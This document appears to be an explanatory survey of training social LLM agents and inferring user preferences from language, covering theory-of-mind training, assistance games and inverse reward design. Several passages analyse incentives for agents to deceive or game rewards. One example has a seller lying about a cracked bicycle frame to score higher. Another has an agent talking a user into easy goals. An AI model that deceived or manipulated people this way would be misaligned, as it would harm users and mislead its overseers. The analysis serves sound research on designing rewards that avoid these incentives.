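Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, train an agent to write down, before it speaks, what it and its partner believe, want, feel or intend. At a given point in a conversation, the model writes two sets of guesses and two possible messages for each. The researchers simulate up to four more turns after each message, and a judge scores how well both characters achieve their goals. They keep the pairs of guesses and messages that average at least 9, or the best pair if none does, and fine-tune the model to reproduce them.

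On the hard scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.26 for goals before training and 5.86 when prompted to write guesses about its partner first. Training on both guesses and messages raised this to 6.32, while training on successful messages alone reached only 5.70. The relationship score, which runs from −5 to 5, rose from 0.58 to 2.17 with prompting and 2.33 with training on both, so most of that gain came from prompting. These scores can't be compared with Sotopia-RL's because GPT-5-mini was the judge and both characters used the same kind of agent.

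The selection rewards useful guesses, whether or not they are correct. If the agent wrongly thinks its friend wants the blanket out of spite, but the conversation goes well, the guess stays in the training example. Hwang and colleagues say they don't try to recover a true mental state. But the simulation contains each character's actual goal, so a developer could at least check guesses about what the partner wants.

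### What a lie would earn

Suppose a seller knows that a bicycle has a cracked frame. If the seller claims that the frame is sound, the seller's goal score is 10 and the buyer's is 3. If the seller reveals the crack and lowers the price, both score 7.

A reward for the seller's result alone, like the one Lewis and colleagues used, gives 10 for the lie and 7 for the truth. The goal part of Sotopia-RL's reward is similar. GPT-4o is instructed to rate how critical an utterance was to the outcome and to ignore its quality, so a decisive lie can get full credit. The relationship score might fall if the buyer discovered the crack during the conversation, but a friendly lie that goes unnoticed might not lower it.

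Yu and colleagues acknowledge that current tests may miss manipulation and deception. Their own safety tests covered toxic text and moral questions, and training did no clear harm on either. However, the agent became worse at keeping secrets, which its reward didn't cover. Its secrecy score on the full set fell from −0.09 to −0.61, on a scale from −10 to 0. Rewarding information exchange can't fully explain this, because training on knowledge alone didn't cause a similar drop.

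Wang and colleagues deduct one or two points from a strategy that breaks social rules or harms the relationship. The judge might penalise the lie for either reason, but honesty isn't a separate criterion. The instructions also penalise revealing the agent's private information or intentions, so a seller who admits to the crack could lose points too.

Hwang and colleagues average the two goal scores, which gives 6.5 for the lie and 7 for the truth. The lie scores lower because it harms the buyer. But if the lie left the buyer with a score of 5 instead of 3, its average would be 7.5, higher than the truth's. The lie would also go unpenalised if the buyer's stated goal were only to get a bicycle for under $100, because the judge would count the sale as a success.

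A more direct approach would be to ask the simulated buyer afterwards whether the frame is sound and penalise the seller for any false belief it caused. The simulation already contains the facts needed for this check, but none of these rewards includes it.

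## Instructions as evidence: inferring the reward from what people say

Developers who train an agent to negotiate or ask clarifying questions decide in advance what earns reward. But an assistant's users differ in what they want and may never state their preferences in full. Another approach makes the user's preferences the reward. The agent doesn't know these preferences at first and treats what the user says as evidence about them.

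This approach grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from what they do. That method normally assumes people act as they would if nobody were learning from them. But someone who knows a robot is watching may behave differently in order to teach it.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. In one example, the person makes two items, then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that inferred a preference for staples from this would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot infers that they value the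 two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. Games in which an agent helps someone whose goal it has to infer are called assistance games.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from a reward that a designer has already written. Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass, and trains it where there is no lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may later drive straight through lava. Inverse reward design treats the written reward, w̃, as evidence about the intended one, w:

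P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · average true reward, under w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment)

The number β sets how good a designer the robot assumes Alice is. Where there is no lava, a reward that penalises it and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so the robot can't tell from her choice which she intended. If the robot plans cautiously, it goes round the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a parallel with pragmatics. The designer corresponds to the speaker and the written reward to the utterance, which the robot interprets in the context where the designer chose it.

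### Advice for a mushroom picker

Most people can't write a reward function, but they can give advice. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) studies a guide who advises tourists on picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of its color (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and its texture (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1). The guide knows these values and can see the first patch, which contains three of the nine kinds of mushroom. The tourist may go on to other patches alone.

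The guide makes one remark. An instruction names a mushroom to take, while a description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". A tourist who takes an instruction literally picks that mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. After a description, the tourist has no reason to expect any other feature to be good or bad, and chooses by

π(a | u, s) ∝ exp(3 · expected value of mushroom a after hearing u)

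where s is the patch. The guide evaluates a remark by the value R(a) of what the tourist would pick:

U_now(u) = Σ π(a | u, s) · R(a), summed over the mushrooms in the visible patch

U_later(u) = the average of the same quantity over all possible patches

U(u) = (1/H) · U_now(u) + (1 − 1/H) · U_later(u)

S(u | w, s, H) ∝ exp(β · U(u))

The horizon H is the number of patches the tourist will visit, including the visible one, and w is the full set of feature values. The last line has the same form as the RSA speaker's rule, but this speaker wants the listener to make good choices rather than to have the right belief.

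Suppose the visible patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid blue one (−2) and a striped blue one (−3). Here are the values of three possible remarks:

| Remark | Visible patch | Average patch | H = 1 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| "Green is +2" | −1.33 | 1.28 | −1.33 | 0.62 | 1.02 |

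The instruction is perfect for the visible patch. But only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom, and in the rest the tourist picks at random from mushrooms worth −1/8 on average, so the average reward per patch is 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · (−1/8) = 0.25. "Blue is −2" works almost as well in the visible patch and also helps in later ones, so it is the best of the three if the tourist visits two to eight patches. For nine or more, the guide should talk about green mushrooms, even though the tourist can't see any yet.

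The horizon therefore measures how much the listener will do unsupervised. As autonomy increases, descriptions become more useful than instructions because they apply to choices the speaker can't foresee. Instructions become more useful when the listener has many options at once, since they always identify the best one and a single description may not.

A listener who knows how guides choose their remarks can reason backwards to the values:

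L(w | u, s) ∝ P(w) · Σ P(H) · S(u | w, s, H), summed over horizons H

The listener sums over horizons because it may not know how far ahead the guide was thinking. If the guide can make only the three remarks in the table, β is 3, and horizons of one and four are equally likely, a guide with a horizon of one gives the instruction 51% of the time and a guide with a horizon of four gives it 13% of the time. Hearing the instruction therefore raises the probability of the short horizon from 50% to 80%, so the tourist should be cautious about applying the instruction elsewhere. This example treats the mushrooms' values as known, but the actual listener doesn't know them, so it considers every possible set of values along with every horizon.

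### What human guides said

Sumers and colleagues had 99 people play the guide. Each advised 28 tourists, who would visit one, two or four patches, by choosing from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. The guides mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to those visiting more, as the model predicts, and 93 of the guides used both.

The researchers then gave the 2,772 remarks to simulated tourists who interpreted them in different ways. On an average patch, random picking would earn 0 and perfect picking would earn 1.75. The last column shows how much reward the tourist lost, compared with perfect picking, while continuing to learn by trial and error.

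| Interpretation | Reward on an average patch | Reward lost over 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes a horizon of one | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes a horizon of four | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Inferring the guide's preferences improved on literal interpretation only for instructions, where it added 0.42 to the reward, because a literal tourist learns nothing from an instruction once the named mushroom is missing. For descriptions, inferring preferences lowered the reward by 0.07.

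That loss comes from the model of the speaker, which assumes that the guide cares only about the tourist's choices. Such a guide has a reason to exaggerate, for example by saying that spotted mushrooms are worth +2 when they are worth +1, so the listener doesn't fully trust the stated value. But the human guides almost always told the truth. A listener that inferred preferences from instructions and took descriptions at face value would have earned about 0.98, more than any of the versions in the table. Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for truth to the model.

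The experiment gives good evidence about how people choose advice when they know the answer, but weaker evidence about conversation. The researchers assigned the mushrooms' values, so nobody was expressing a preference of their own. The guides made one remark to each tourist and never saw what happened. The model also included no penalty for talking.

### What "the JetBlue flight" reveals

Choosing among three flights, a traveller says, "I'd like the JetBlue flight," which is also the most expensive. That is enough for an agent to book this trip, but to choose the next flight without asking, it has to work out why the traveller wanted this one. A preference for JetBlue and a preference for expensive flights explain the choice equally well, but a traveller who wanted an expensive flight would more likely have called it "the expensive flight".

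Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, built a model of this reasoning. Their speaker chooses words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe a lasting preference, w:

S(u | w, flights) = α · P_action(u | w, flights) + (1 − α) · P_reward(u | w)

In an invented example, one traveller likes JetBlue, another likes expensive flights, and α is 0.5, the value Lin and colleagues used. Either phrase identifies the flight, so P_action is 0.5 for both travellers. If P_reward for "the JetBlue flight" is 0.9 for the first traveller and 0.1 for the second, the formula gives 0.7 and 0.3. An agent that starts with equal probabilities for the two travellers would then give the JetBlue fan a probability of 0.7, whereas the choice of flight alone would have left it at 0.5. The agent should also allow for the possibility that the traveller prefers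 cheap flights when the airline is the same.

To test the model, the researchers paired up online workers. One, the speaker, was assigned preferences over eight features of a flight, and the other, the assistant, had to book the right flight over several rounds. Both earned more if the assistant chose correctly without asking for further help, so the speaker had a reason to share information that would be useful later. The researchers used the conversations to estimate each speaker's preferences, then had the model choose a flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three.

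| Evidence used | Right flight in new sets |
|---|---|
| Only which flight the words picked out | 52.8% |
| Only the preferences the words described | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Lin and colleagues describe the improvement over the first row as 12%. This is a relative figure, equal to 6.3 percentage points, and the words alone account for five of those points. For comparison, a model that knew exactly three of the eight preferences, chosen at random, and nothing about the others would score 60.2%.

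The words helped most early on, because speakers tended to mention whatever mattered most to them. Later they kept mentioning the same thing, while each new choice of flight revealed something about the other features. An idealised model that always used whichever single source worked better for that round reached 62.9%, so models could still get better at judging whether a remark was about this flight or about flights in general.

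These figures probably overstate the method's performance somewhat. The test set was the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the two people had understood each other best. The model also learned from finished conversations and never booked flights in live ones.

### When people aren't teaching

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the person a reason to teach the robot, and *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) also assumes that people act informatively to make the robot more helpful. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens if a robot relies on this assumption but the person is just doing the task.

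In one of their examples, a robot watches someone take a paved path and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. A person who isn't teaching would walk on the grass half the time if it were allowed. If the robot started out thinking the grass was equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, it should assign a probability of 1/3 to its being allowed. A teacher would have walked on the grass, if it were allowed, to show that it was fine. A robot that expects teaching therefore concludes with probability 1 that the grass is off limits. This is the same kind of inference as the one from "some" to "not all", and it goes wrong if the person never thought about what the robot would conclude.

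Milli and Dragan proved that one mistake is never better than the other. Let H₀ be a person who acts without teaching and R₀ the robot that interprets this person best. Let H₁ be a person who teaches R₀, and R₁ the robot that interprets the teacher best. If U is the payoff they share, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to its own kind of person. The middle step holds because teaching never makes the robot it is aimed at do worse. So on any task, a literal robot paired with a person who teaches does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching paired with a person who isn't teaching.

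They also used data from 60 people who moved through a grid to a goal, where tiles of some colors took away points. Half the instructions asked people only to score well themselves, and the other half told them that a learner would watch and then try a different grid. The robots had to infer which colors were dangerous. The literal robot did slightly better even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

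Part of the reason is that not everyone asked to teach did so. The teaching model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixed group, the accuracy of the robot designed for teachers fell to 90%, while the accuracy of the literal robot hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the whole result, so the real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways too.

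A mixture of the two models of people predicted the teachers' moves far better than either model alone, but using it didn't make the robot more accurate. Milli and Dragan show that better prediction can even make inference worse. In their proof, one signal could come from either of two goals. The better model correctly predicts that both goals produce the signal equally often, which leaves the robot undecided. The worse model wrongly links the signal to the second goal, but that goal is twice as common in the data, so the robot guesses correctly more often. The worse model helps because the robot also starts with a wrong estimate of how common each goal is, and the two errors partly cancel. Correcting only one error in such a system may therefore not improve its accuracy.

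Summing over horizons in the mushroom model addresses this objection. The listener considers several possible horizons and uses the remark to update their probabilities, rather than assuming that the speaker is teaching for the long term. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated a guide who considered only the visible patch and a listener who assumed a longer horizon. This listener generalised too far and did worse than a literal one. A listener who inferred the horizon avoided this problem but drew more cautious conclusions.

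The human data support the reply only in part. The listener that inferred the horizon earned slightly more than the one that knew it, presumably because people don't follow the model exactly even when they know how many patches lie ahead. Even the listeners that assumed a fixed horizon beat the literal one, unlike the robots in Milli and Dragan's grid. Literal interpretation is a weaker baseline for instructions because it discards them as soon as the situation changes. Uncertainty about the horizon did not correct the listener's mistaken distrust of honest descriptions, because uncertainty protects an agent only against the errors that its designer anticipated.

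### Assistance games for language models

*AssistanceZero* (2025) presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF and argues that they remove incentives to deceive, because the assistant's performance depends on the user's true preferences rather than their feedback. A faulty program that convinced a rater, like those in Wen and colleagues' experiment, would earn no reward.

In training, a developer can score an assistant this way if the simulated user's preferences are known. Once deployed, the assistant has only its estimate of what the user wants, so the protection is only as good as that estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the assistant can pursue the wrong goal even while trying to help.

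Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set up their clarifying agent, REVOIR, as an assistance game. User and agent share one reward, which depends on the user's hidden intent. After each message, the agent should apply the pragmatic listener's rule, multiplying the probability of each possible intent by the probability that a user with that intent would have sent the message.

In practice, the researchers replace the second probability with a language model's rating of how well each intent fits the conversation. Typos and length often affect the probabilities that language models give to text, though they have little to do with what the user wants. The rating avoids that problem but makes the speaker model hard to inspect, since nobody has written down how users choose their words. In the tests, the agent's internal model of the user did at least differ from the simulated user, and the researchers report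 that REVOIR tolerated some inaccuracy in that model.

Most assistance games also assume that the goal stays fixed. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*. In their example, a shopper begins with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for 12, and later rules out dairy. Their agent, GOOD, keeps a list of possible goals in plain language. A language model adds and removes goals as the conversation goes on, and another step ranks them to guide the agent's next action.

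In tests with simulated users, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents without a goal list on shopping, household and coding tasks, at a modestly higher cost per round. Language models did most of the judging, but in a small check on two of the tasks, human scores for the agents' actions ranked the methods in much the same order. Because the goal list is readable, a user could correct a goal before the agent acted on it, though Ma and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

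Their framework lets goals change and defines the reward as the number of current goals that the agent has satisfied. An agent trained to maximise this reward could therefore do well by talking the shopper into several easy goals. GOOD isn't trained on this reward, but training on it would make it hard to tell wishes the agent had planted from the user's own, as with DiscoverLLM's proposals.

A language model can also write the model of a person and leave the inference to a conventional program. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) does this for inverse planning, which infers a person's goals by finding the ones that would make their actions sensible. The language model reads a description of the situation and writes the rules, the possible goals and what the person can see. The program then calculates how likely each goal is. Its results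 matched human judgments better than the results of larger models that reasoned in words, and got worse when a language model also did the final step. The tests covered actions in small grid worlds, such as a student walking towards a food truck. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) applies inverse planning to instructions.

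### What the inference costs

Listeners of this kind have to consider what a person with different preferences would have said, and the number of possible sets of preferences grows quickly with the number of features. Even in the mushroom game, six features with five possible values each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 sets. The listener has to compare every available remark under each one.

In inverse reward design, the alternatives are all the reward functions Alice might have written, and predicting the behaviour each would produce requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use approximations, such as a random sample of alternatives. Lin and colleagues compare each remark only with a fixed list of short remarks from their training data.

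Planning for both parties is harder still. For general cooperative games with private information, the standard algorithms take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is exponentially easier, because only the person has private information. The game reduces to planning for a single agent, with a hidden state for each pairing of a world state and a possible preference. That is still too many states when a preference can be anything a person can put into words. In *AssistanceZero*'s house-building game, agents trained with PPO easily built houses when given the goal but had trouble helping when they weren't.

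Agents based on language models reduce computation by considering only a few goals. REVOIR used five possible intents and five candidate questions on its question-answering task, so trying every question on every intent takes 25 simulated replies per turn. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran their widest comparison of settings on an 8-billion-parameter model to limit computation.

A short list of candidates can also leave out what the user wants. Ma and colleagues tested this with 30 multiple-choice questions. When the candidates included rewordings of the right answer, GOOD's pairwise comparisons ranked one of them first every time, while asking a model directly succeeded 56% to 63% of the time. When a language model generated the candidates, GOOD's method was right only 33% of the time, about as often as a model that was just given the question and asked for the answer (37%).
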